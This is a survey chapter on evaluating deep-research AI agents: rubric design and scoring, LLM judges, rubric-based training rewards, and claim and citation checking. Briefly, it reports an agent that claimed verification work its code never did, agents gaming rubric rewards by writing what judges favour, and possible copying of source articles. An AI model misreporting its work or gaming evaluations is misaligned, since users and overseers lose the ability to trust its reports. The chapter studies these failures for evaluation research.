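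Rankings can change with the judge. In *CompareDR*, GPT-5.5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings of four agents had a Spearman correlation of only 0.4. A panel of judges from different model families could reduce favouritism towards one family and correct some gaps in knowledge, since more than 80% of the knowledge errors in DeepResearch RewardBench came from one Qwen model. However, all three judges relied on the wrong qualities at about the same rate, and adding more judges with the same habit would increase agreement without correcting the error.

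## Writing and applying rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgement of a report with many narrow ones, which leaves a judge less room to reward length or impressive-looking detail. But in LongJudgeBench, rubrics made judges more accurate on some kinds of text and less accurate on others. How well a rubric works depends largely on who writes the items, how they word them and how they combine the verdicts.

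### From a vague criterion to checkable items

Suppose transport researchers want to credit a report for "good analysis of the effect on car use". Two markers could easily disagree about whether a report has it. The criterion "Gives the share of rides that replaced a car trip" is easier to apply, but a report could meet it with a made-up figure. "States that 9% of rides in the city's 2024 survey replaced a car trip" (an invented example) contains the answer, so the marker only has to look for it in the report.

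Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, require each rubric item to contain the answer, be essential to the question, and check a single fact or inference. They would reject an item that checks only whether a report "gave reasons for labor loss" in small cities, and accept one that names the reason, a mismatch in the structure of jobs. They criticize an item from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, that asks for a brief description of common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge without medical knowledge can tell whether a report lists causes, but not whether they are correct. The problem is worse for research questions, because the answer may be in documents the judge has never seen.

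The drawback is that such items require a settled answer. If a newer survey puts the share of replaced car trips at 11%, a report that uses that figure fails the item, even though the report is more up to date than the rubric. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by stating in time-sensitive questions which period the report should cover. When experts disagree on a question, there may be no single answer to put in the item.

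Items can also overlap. If one requires the share of rides that replaced car trips and another requires the report to separate those rides from ones that replaced walks, a single sentence can determine whether the report meets both. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a consultant with more than 15 years of experience reviewed the criteria to remove overlaps and make sure nothing important was missing. *Mind2Web 2* arranges its items in a tree, so narrow items can sit under the broader requirement they belong to.

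### Calculating the score

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, give each item a weight $w_i$ between −5 and +5. The judge's verdict $m_i$ is 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partly satisfied and 0 for not satisfied. The score for a report is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i \, m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

An item with a negative weight describes a fault, so "satisfied" means the report has that fault. The denominator includes only positive weights, so a report that meets every requirement and has no faults gets 100%. Here is an invented rubric for the question about bike-share schemes and car trips.

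| Item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the share of rides that replaced a car trip | +5 | Satisfied | 5 |
| Explains how researchers estimate the trips people would otherwise have made | +4 | Partly satisfied | 2 |
| Counts the mileage of the vans that move bikes between stations | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Compares at least two cities | +3 | Satisfied | 3 |
| Presents an operator's publicity as independent evidence | −4 | Satisfied | −4 |

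The positive weights total 15 and the report earns 6 points, so it scores 40%. Without the publicity it would have scored 10/15, or 67%. If the judge could answer only yes or no and treated partial success as failure, the report would earn 4 points and score 27%. A yes-or-no scale can also raise a score, because a report that only partly commits a fault avoids the half penalty it would receive on the three-level scale.

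A report that satisfied only the last item would score −27%. EvalScope, a program for running such tests, keeps negative scores for ResearchRubrics. *DRACO* (2026), a test from the search company Perplexity, raises them to zero and has much heavier penalties. A positive item adds at most 20 points, while a dangerous medical recommendation can subtract 500, which is usually enough to reduce the score for that question to zero. But the final score is an average over 100 questions, so a zero on one question lowers it by at most one percentage point. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent gives dangerous advice should look separately at the items that penalize it.

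*DRACO* also reports an unweighted pass rate, which counts the positive items that a report satisfies and the faults that it avoids. The bike-share report would get 2 out of 5. Even an empty report would pass about 11% of *DRACO*'s 3,934 items, because 415 of them describe faults and an empty report avoids them all.

### One rubric for every question, or one for each

A shared rubric makes it possible to compare an agent's weaknesses across questions. *DEER* uses the same 101 items for all 50 of its questions. To write them, experts drew on 80 existing standards for reports from 20 fields and settled on seven dimensions:

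- how well the report fulfils the request
- soundness of the analysis
- coherence of the structure
- format and style
- integrity of the information
- sufficiency of the information
- ethics

The experts divided these into 25 subdimensions and then into items, which an LLM judge scores from 1 to 10. (A separate check of claims and sources covers the two information dimensions.)

A rubric item that applies to every question can cover gaps in reasoning in general, but it can't specify which gaps a physicist would notice. *DEER* therefore gives the judge guidance for each question, with an expert's list of the content an adequate report should cover. The paper tests what each part of the method contributes by adding the parts one at a time, using 45 reports with two expert ratings each. The figures are averages over five LLM judges.

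| What the judge receives | Pearson correlation with experts | Agreement on pairs of reports | Agreement among the judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall score | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Plus the dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Plus the 101 items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Plus guidance for each question | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two experts compared | 0.81 | 79% | |

The fine-grained items added nothing on their own, while the guidance helped on every measure. A judge who is given "sound analysis" broken into smaller parts still doesn't know what sound analysis of a particular problem looks like. With only 45 reports, a small difference such as that between 0.66 and 0.64 means little, but the gain from guidance is larger, and judges also agreed with each other more when they had it. The guidance is close to a rubric for each question, so *DEER* works best when it combines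 both approaches.

Question-specific rubrics also did better in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which used rubrics to train an agent. Training with rubrics from a model that had learned from human preferences produced a better agent than training with general rubrics written by people. It also produced a better agent than training with GPT-5's question-specific rubrics, so being specific was not enough. The researchers tested the agents on DeepResearch Bench, where the judge writes new criteria for every question, which may somewhat favor this approach. *RubricAtlas* falls between general and question-specific rubrics, with one rubric for each type of report.

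### Verdicts, item size and weights

Sharma and colleagues compared LLM judges with nine human annotators on 303 reports. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 for three-level verdicts, which allow partial credit. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. Part of the gap arises because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts but 0.33 with three. If the scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the midpoints of the two ranges become about 0.48 and 0.33, so yes-or-no verdicts still score higher, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

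Partial credit raised the scores of the three agents in the study by six to eight percentage points and did not change their order. With partial credit, Gemini's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without it, Gemini's scored 61.5%. The often-quoted result that leading agents met less than 68% of the rubric therefore includes partial credit. The public grading program uses yes-or-no verdicts, so its results are not comparable with that figure.

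Smaller items are easier to check, but they can distort the total. Li and colleagues use an average of 71 items per question, compared with 39 in DRACO and 26 in ResearchRubrics, and weight them all equally. A topic with 20 small facts therefore counts 20 times as much as one important conclusion. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research met 40% of the items for finding information, 50% of those for analysis and 89% of those for presentation, but only 45% overall. A total that low means that presentation makes up at most about a ninth of the items. That proportion may be sensible, but it seems to result more from the number of facts in the source articles than from a decision about how much presentation matters.

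Long rubrics also cost more to apply, unless the judge handles many items at once. Li and colleagues tested this on ten reports that people had marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $0.20 per report when given the whole rubric in one request and $0.83 when given five items at a time. Accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 92.3% for all five batch sizes. The ten reports have about 700 items in total, so the best and worst batch sizes differ by about 13 verdicts. The choice of judge mattered at least as much. GPT-5 agreed with people on 88.4% of items, compared with 91.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same batch size.

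Weights seem to have little effect on rankings. *DRACO* ranks its seven systems in the same order with and without weights, and removing the weights from RACE made almost no difference either. Weights matter more for a single report. Sharma and colleagues call items with weights of ±4 or ±5 mandatory and the rest optional. They point out that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or a solid report that lacks polish. Reporting the mandatory items separately would distinguish these cases, which adjusting the weights would not do.

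### Who writes the items

People wrote all 2,593 rubric items in ResearchRubrics. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second reviewed them until both experts were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per item, including the time spent on the questions. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or technology and were good at designing such tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew, but a question about history did not necessarily go to a historian.

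Human contributions to a rubric are most visible in the items the question does not ask for but a knowledgeable reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment. These made up 39% of the items and 45% to 49% of an agent's failures on an average question that had any.

The same study found that including short examples in the items raised macro-F1 for yes-or-no verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model rewrite the items with more detail lowered it by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is not much better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the items' meaning and emphasis. If so, the judge was answering slightly different questions from the human annotators. The result is a good reason not to let a model embellish finished items, but it is weaker evidence about items that a model writes from scratch and people then correct.

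Li and colleagues take that second route. They chose 132 articles by experts, such as journal reviews and reports by public institutions, and had a language model turn each into a question and a rubric. A judge then applied the rubric to the article. If the article failed more than a tenth of the items for information or analysis, the model started again. Annotators and experts corrected the results. The experts spent more than 400 hours on this, or about two and a half minutes per item. The judge was 91.8% accurate on the ten reports that people had marked.

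When Li and colleagues published their results in January 2026, no agent met half of the 9,430 rubric items. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard has since listed a top score of 56.1% on 130 of the tasks. The shortfall is weaker evidence of a gap between agents and human experts than Li and colleagues suggest. The expert articles score at least 90% on information and analysis because the items come from them. A second expert who wrote about the same question without seeing the article would, like an agent, choose different facts, and might score well below 90%. A fairer measure of the gap would also score articles by other experts.

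An agent may also find the source article online and copy the answers. Li and colleagues told the agents not to open the article and removed credit for items that a report had answered by citing it. They acknowledge that instructions alone can't guarantee that an agent will obey.

For *DRACO*, Perplexity sampled 1,000 difficult user requests from September and October 2025, choosing ones after which the user had seemed dissatisfied. Language models removed personal details, made the requests more specific and filtered them, and staff checked the final 100. Twenty-six experts then wrote the rubrics with help from a language model, spending 45 to 60 minutes on each first draft. *DRACO* mentions an internal study of how well LLM judges agree with people, which guided the choice of judge, but gives no figures from it.

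*DRACO*'s scores depend heavily on the judge, even though its rubric items are precise. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems stayed in the same order. Sonnet gave two Claude models 10 and 12 points more than Gemini did, while its scores for the Google and OpenAI agents were within three points of Gemini's. Sonnet may be biased toward its own model family, although GPT-5.2 also scored the Claude models relatively high.

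Perplexity's agent came first in *DRACO*, but it was last of three in ResearchRubrics and seventh of eight in Li and colleagues' test. The tests probably used different versions of the agent, since the one in *DRACO* ran on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Perplexity made *DRACO* harder for its own agent by choosing requests that had gone badly for its product and sending a rubric back for revision if the agent scored above 90%. But the questions reflect what Perplexity's customers ask, which is also what its developers are likely to work on.

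In a more recent test, experts still disagreed about some carefully written items. For *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 4,500 hours writing 4,014 items for 203 questions from work and everyday life. When two or three experts marked 402 of these items, they disagreed on 65, or 16%, before discussing them (kappa 0.715). The best of 11 judge settings, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the final human verdicts on 84% of items, so its error rate was about the same as the experts' initial rate of disagreement.

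Consistent verdicts were not always correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash without its reasoning mode gave the same verdict three times in a row on 99% of items, but only 76% of its verdicts were right. Taking a majority vote over three runs of the same judge barely improved accuracy. Even so, the ranking of agents by rubric score was close to a human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of 12 agents with a score of 63.4%.

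| Test | Who wrote the items | Items | Items per question | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Experts | 2,593 | 26 | Macro-F1 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Wang and colleagues | Experts | 4,014 | 20 | Accuracy 84% |
| *DEER* | Experts, with guidance for each question | 101 | 101 (the same for all) | Correlation 0.73 for whole reports |
| *DRACO* | Experts with help from a model | 3,934 | 39 | No figures |
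| Li and colleagues | A model, from experts' articles, with corrections by experts | 9,430 | 71 | Accuracy 92% on ten reports |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the statistics, judges and reports all differ. But Li and colleagues' high accuracy is consistent with the idea that a judge makes fewer mistakes when the item contains the answer. Some other tests have far more items in total. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 questions and about 7.5 items per question, or about 160,000 items in all, drawn partly from survey articles. Huang and colleagues automatically generated 44,102 items from Wikipedia for 144 questions, or about 306 per question.

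### Keeping only the items that judges agree on

When a model writes thousands of rubric items, many will be vague or useless, and checking them by hand takes up much of the effort saved. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) use agreement among LLM judges to select the good items in *FinResearchBench II*. They took 104 questions from users of a Chinese financial research service and collected reports from ten commercial agents. Language models read the reports and proposed 14,450 yes-or-no items. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro then applied each item to all ten reports on its question.

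Luan and colleagues kept an item only if the three judges agreed on it for all ten reports, which left 3,687 items. They then dropped items that got the same verdict on all ten reports, because these don't help distinguish one agent from another. That left 2,600, or 18% of the original list. On the final rubric, Kimi's agent scored highest with 58.6% and Perplexity's lowest with 22.2%.

To justify using models for this, the researchers compared the three judges with three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, on 4,052 verdicts. The average kappa was 0.694 between a judge and an analyst and 0.622 between two analysts. A judge can agree with analysts more than they agree with each other if each analyst has habits that nobody else shares. The table shows how often each panel was unanimous.

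| | Judges unanimous | Judges split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts unanimous | 2,867 | 245 | 3,112 |
| Analysts split | 569 | 371 | 940 |
| Total | 3,436 | 616 | 4,052 |

Where both panels were unanimous, they gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time, but these are the easiest cases. Where the analysts were split, the judges were still unanimous 61% of the time (569 of 940). Agreement among models is therefore a poor sign that people would agree too. The three judges may have detected something that one analyst missed, or they may share a simpler reading of the item. Luan and colleagues call the surviving items "gold", but say this means that the items are reproducible and informative, not that each one is proven correct.

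Requiring judges to agree on ten reports in a row is also very strict. An item they agree on 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing, assuming the reports are independent tests. Many of the discarded items may therefore be reasonable ones with an occasional borderline case.

The filter probably removes more of the items that need judgement. In a separate test, Luan and colleagues ran the same judge three times on the same items, and its verdict changed on 10.0% of insight items and 6.9% of instruction-following items. At those rates, about 35% of insight items and 49% of instruction-following items would get steady verdicts across ten reports. These estimates are rough, because the actual filter compares three judges and the verdicts on one item are not independent. Luan and colleagues do not report how many items of each type there were before and after filtering, which would show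 directly whether the filter removes more insight items.

The item "Names three risks to the share price" would probably survive such a filter, but "weighs the risks convincingly" might not. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard. Leaving out any one of the three judges barely changed the ranking (Spearman correlation 0.988). But an investor who wants to know which agent reasons best needs the items the filter is most likely to discard. Evaluators could keep those items in a separate list, have several people mark them and publish how much the markers disagreed.

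Another limitation is that models proposed the items after reading the ten agents' reports, so a point that every agent missed was unlikely to become an item. Of the 3,687 items that passed the agreement filter, 1,056 were true of all ten reports and only 31 were true of none. Li and colleagues' items come from experts' articles, so they are better for finding points that all agents leave out.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

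Developers also use rubric scores to train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent writes several reports on the same question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the agent more likely to write reports like the higher-scoring ones. A common method called GRPO compares each report only with the others on the same question, so the agent learns nothing from a rubric item that all of them satisfy or all of them fail.

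Fixed rubrics are a problem because an improving agent eventually satisfies most of the items. DR Tulu, an open agent with 8 billion parameters, changes its rubrics during training. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as basing criteria on search results and developing them from the agent's own reports.

In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) train one model both to choose the criteria and to write the reports. They reward the model for choosing criteria under which its repeated reports reach similar conclusions. Criteria that led every report to the same wrong conclusion would earn that reward too. The researchers treat consistency as a sign of stability, not of correctness, and use a fixed outside program to limit which criteria the model can choose.

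DeepRubric uses fixed rubrics but builds them from evidence, whereas most methods start from a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain. A model takes a topic, divides it into narrower and narrower questions, and finds documents that answer each one. It then selects about five of the narrowest questions, turns them into a rubric of about seven items, and writes a research question that asks for exactly that information. GPT-5.1 checked the results, revising 91.5% and dropping 7.9%, which left about 9,000 questions.

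During training, a judge scores each item from 0 to 4. The rubric supplies half of the reward:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citations}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The last part rewards the agent for using its search tools up to six times. Further searches don't raise its score.

The resulting agent averaged 68.3 on three tests of long answers, up from 60.8 before reinforcement learning. DR Tulu, which is the same size, averaged 68.2, but its reinforcement learning took 9,700 hours of processor time, against 750 for DeepRubric. To test whether the evidence was responsible, Zhu, Wei and colleagues kept the questions and replaced the rubrics. In a shorter training run, the agent averaged 67.1 with the evidence-based rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics that the model wrote after a search. Without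 GPT-5.1's revisions, the evidence-based rubrics still led to an average of 65.6, so most of their advantage does not come from the stronger model that corrected them.

A more direct test compared 750 reports with altered copies in which three to five facts, such as names and dates, were false. The evidence-based rubrics failed to score the original report higher in 46 cases, and rubrics written after a search failed in 99. The rubrics have only about seven items per question, so most sentences in a long report go unchecked. Training an agent on the rubric reward alone does little to make those sentences accurate, which is why the separate reward for citations matters.

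Rubric scores can also rise without reports getting better overall. Zhu, Wei and colleagues give results at two points in each agent's training. The following results are for AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, a test with scientific questions. The overall score is the average of the other four columns.

| Agent and training steps | Rubric | Precision of the answer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
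|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, 1,000 | 84.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| DeepRubric, 75 | 85.3 | 93.7 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| DeepRubric, 140 | 86.4 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.0 |

With 900 more training steps, DR Tulu gained almost five points on the rubric, but its citations got slightly worse and its overall score hardly changed. The trade-off is mild, and DR Tulu improved by 3.2 and 1.6 points on the other two tests. DeepRubric shows no such trade-off, although its training run was much shorter. All three tests rely on LLM judges, so an agent may also gain points by learning to write what those judges rate highly.

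DeepRubric's test scores stopped rising, and could fall, after about one pass through its 9,000 training questions. The agent may have begun to learn those particular questions instead of better ways to do research. When the researchers doubled both the number of questions, to 18,000, and the number of training steps, to 280, the average score rose to 69.4.

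## Measuring reliability by checking claims and citations

A rubric checks only what its writers thought to list, so a false sentence that no item covers doesn't lower a report's score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examined how often this happens with medical answers by adding clinically meaningful errors and scoring both versions against the rubrics of three benchmarks. The two versions most often tied on all three. HealthBench's rubrics had the highest AUROC, 0.599, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the original answer always scores higher. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, and its rubrics did little better than guessing. The evidence-based rubrics in *DeepRubric* did far better on research reports, but each altered report there contained several false facts that a rubric could catch.

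An LLM judge can also miss invented work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed to have checked its results against a catalogue of 44 items from two historical texts, but the code it ran contains no such catalogue. The report also claimed that the agent had coded both texts in full, although its tool had cut them short. An LLM judge gave the report full marks on every dimension without comparing it with the code.

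Claim checking starts from the report's own statements and looks for evidence for each one.

### Three questions about one claim

Suppose a report includes the claim that 9% of a city's bike-share rides replaced a car trip, with a link to a web page. A reader might want to know whether the figure is true, whether the page supports it, and whether the page is trustworthy and current. The answers can differ, since the figure could be true even if the page doesn't support it.

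| Situation | Claim true? | Page supports it? | Page trustworthy and current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old press release from the operator gives 9%, but the latest independent survey found 4% | No | Yes | No |
| The latest survey found 9%, but the link leads to the city's guide to helmets | Yes | No | Yes |
| The latest survey found 9%, and the link leads to an anonymous blog that repeats the figure | Yes | Yes | No |

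Most automatic checks test only whether sources support the claims, even when their names suggest something else. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) calls its support check "factual accuracy", but a true claim fails it if the cited page doesn't contain the fact. The hallucination score in QRC-Eval works similarly. *DEER* is unusual in also scoring the reliability and diversity of the references.

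### From a paragraph to a score

The following invented passage has one link, after its second sentence: "The city opened its scheme in 2021. In a 2024 survey of members, 9% said their last ride had replaced a car trip and 52% said it had replaced a walk. The scheme has therefore done little for traffic."

A language model first splits the passage into claims. The second sentence contains two, one about car trips and one about walks. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) has the model separate parallel facts and keep conditions and qualifiers attached to the facts they limit. If the model drops "of members", the claim covers all riders, and the checker may reject a claim that isn't in the report. If the model leaves the two percentages in one claim, an error in one makes the checker reject both.

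The model can also miss claims. In a test for *DEER*, GPT-5-mini recovered 92% of the content in a reference set of claims. But it produced 5.5 claims per paragraph, compared with 7.2 in the reference set, so it had apparently merged some claims.

Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "The scheme has done little for traffic" needs the name of the city, and if the report compares several cities, the model may add the wrong one. Even a perfect checker would then be assessing a claim the report didn't make. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) address this in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* by extracting a claim only when the model is confident of the right interpretation. This is sensible, but the vaguest sentences then go unchecked and do not lower the score.

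The next step is to match claims to their evidence, but it is often unclear which sentences a link is meant to support. Onweller and colleagues assign a link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. In this example, that would include the opening date, which a survey about car trips may well not mention. Wu and colleagues treat a link in the same paragraph only as a possible source for a claim, and tell the judge to check whether it supports that claim. The extraction prompt in *DeepResearchGym* excludes books and papers cited without a web address, so a claim with a good printed source counts as having none.

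A checker that has the right page may still miss the relevant passage. Chen and colleagues save money by having a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, summarise each page before the judge reads it. If the summary omits the 9%, the judge will find insufficient evidence. *PROBE*, a benchmark that tests each step of such checks separately, found that models are worst at finding evidence.

The judge then decides whether the page supports the claim. A careless judge might accept "9% of rides replaced a car trip" because the page contains "9%", "ride" and "car trip", although the figure comes from a survey that asked members only about their last ride. Chen and colleagues have the judge choose between "supported", "contradicted" and "insufficient". Onweller and colleagues give a zero to any claim that the page contradicts, omits or leaves uncertain, so the score doesn't show whether a claim was false or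 just missing from the page.

Finally, the score depends on which claims are counted. Suppose a report has 60 claims, 40 of which have a link, and the linked pages support 30 of those. The report scores 75% if only linked claims count and 50% if all claims do. Chen and colleagues report both figures, calling the first citation faithfulness and the second claim groundedness. An agent could raise its citation faithfulness by deleting the links from its doubtful claims, but this would not raise its claim groundedness.

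### FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and ALCE

Four methods from 2023 and 2024 supplied most of the formulas now in use. Min and colleagues published FActScore in 2023 and tried it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. It is the share of an answer's small factual claims that the evidence supports:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

This measures only precision, so an answer can score well by containing very little. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims with web searches and adds a form of recall. If *S* is the number of supported claims, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of supported claims that a reader would want,

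$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

with a score of 0 if no claim has support.

The table applies both formulas to the three bike-share reports, with *K* set to 40. Report D is a new, cautious report that gives only the opening dates of five schemes, all correct.

| Invented example | Supported claims | FActScore | F1@40 | Key points present |
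|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 38 of 40 | 95% | 0.95 | 4 of 10 |
| Report B | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.78 | 9 of 10 |
| Report C | 36 of 40 | 90% | 0.90 | 8 of 10 |
| Report D | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.22 | 0 of 10 |

Report D has a perfect FActScore but is useless. SAFE ranks it last, but only because *K* is 40. With a *K* of 5, D would score 1.00 and rank first again. SAFE still ranks A above C, although A leaves out most of what the reader needed, because any supported claim counts towards SAFE's recall. Recall of key points is a separate measure. Padding Report B with 20 opening dates would also raise its supported share from 70% to 79% without correcting any errors.

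VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. It would skip "cycling is a joy" or "cities should consider the costs", which FActScore would try to split and check. This suits research reports, which mix findings with advice. But VeriScore doesn't prevent padding with easily verified facts, such as opening dates.

These methods look for independent evidence and ignore the report's own citations. ALCE, introduced by Gao and colleagues in 2023, checks the citations instead:

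$$\text{Citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{Citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that help to support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

For recall, the judge reads all of a claim's cited passages together and checks whether they fully support it. For precision, a citation fails if the claim lacks that full support, or if the citation does not support the claim alone and the other citations are sufficient without it. The following invented report has four claims.

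| Claim | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P supports it alone; Q adds nothing | Yes | P |
| 2 | R and S each support half | Yes | R and S |
| 3 | T does not support it | No | None |
| 4 | None | No | None |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* would score claim 2 lower because it scores each source separately, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. R and S would each get 0, even though together they support the whole claim. Research reports often combine sources like this, so judging the sources together makes more sense.

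It is also unclear how well existing fact-checkers work on research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that most target simple claims on general subjects, and that no benchmark had tested them on such reports.

### Checking a whole report

FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, uses a language model to pair each cited statement with its link and a judge to decide whether the linked page supports the statement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes FACT's two results as citation accuracy, the share of pairs that are supported, and citation count, the number of supported pairs per report. A report like D, with its five correct dates, would have a low count, but the count also rewards length. A report with 60 supported citations out of 120 would beat one with 45 out of 50 on the count, despite having 60 unsupported citations instead of five.

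FACT checks only cited statements, but *ReportBench*, by Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), also checks uncited ones. For each cited statement, GPT-4o finds the most relevant passage on the linked page and compares it with the statement. The researchers remove uncited statements that are common knowledge or that the report supports elsewhere. For each remaining uncited statement, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web and give three verdicts each, and the majority verdict is used. These are the July 2025 results for reports on the topics of 100 published survey papers.

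| System | Cited statements per report | Page supports them | Uncited statements per report | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 79% | 38.9 | 96% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 73% | 49.6 | 92% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.9 | 74% | 17.1 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 59% | 9.4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.1 | 45% | 11.5 | 99% |
| o3 | 16.2 | 31% | 11.5 | 82% |

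Uncited statements scored higher than cited ones for every system, but the two percentages are not comparable. A cited statement passes only if the page it cites supports it. Uncited statements are tested for truth instead, and pass if the two Gemini models can find evidence anywhere on the web. The six votes are also less independent than they look, because they come from two models of the same family. Both models appear in the table, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest score for uncited statements.

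OpenAI's agent, which ran on o3, produced about 70 supported statements per report, compared with five for o3 with basic search tools. The researchers suspect the agent has an extra writing stage. Part of the gap may also be because o3 could use its tools only five times.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) avoids the mismatch between the two tests by checking all statements, cited or not, against outside evidence. It labels each one "right", "wrong" or "unknown".

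Some uncited claims have a source cited in another sentence. *Thomson* found that models often cite a claim only the first time they make it. If nothing in the paragraph supports or contradicts a claim, its method checks whether a claim that has already passed implies it. This avoids penalizing writers for not repeating links, but if the earlier claim passed by mistake, every repetition of it will wrongly pass too.

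*DEER* goes back to the sources themselves. It sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation, and types B and C rely on citations elsewhere in the report. Types D to F are structural, impossible to verify or without an identifiable source, and *DEER* does not check them against sources. For an uncited sentence $s_i$, a language model finds the earlier sentences $R(s_i)$ on which it depends. If $C(s)$ is the set of citations in a sentence *s*, the judge uses

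$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

which is the sentence's own citations plus those of the sentences behind it. Suppose a report cites one page for 2 million rides a year and another for 9% of rides replacing a car trip. It then concludes, without a link, that the scheme avoids 180,000 car trips. Neither page contains that number, but a judge with both pages can confirm it. A careful judge would also ask whether the two figures are for the same year.

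Judges are worse at sorting claims than at checking them. In *DEER*'s tests, their F1 score was 65% to 69% for sorting claims and up to 92% for deciding whether a claim was supported. A claim wrongly sorted into types D to F is never checked. Checking 20 claims per request was more accurate than checking them one at a time, and it cost $3.46 per thousand claims instead of $12.84. Adding a retrieval step cut the cost to $0.95 but lowered the F1 score to 87%.

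The claim checks in *DEER* reveal differences that its quality scores miss. When GPT-5 with reasoning could search the web, its structure score barely changed, from 7.00 to 6.97 out of 10, but its information integrity score rose from 2.11 to 5.63.

### Audits of citations in 2026

In a May 2026 study, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. The researchers checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim.

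| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would learn little about whether those pages support the claims. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (59%) did better than Sonnet 4.5 (52%).

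When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and the pages were still on topic. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, which is plausible, but the rule for assigning links may exaggerate it. If longer research leads to longer passages between links, the rule will match more sentences to pages that were never meant to support them. Counting the sentences per link at each tool-call limit would help settle this.

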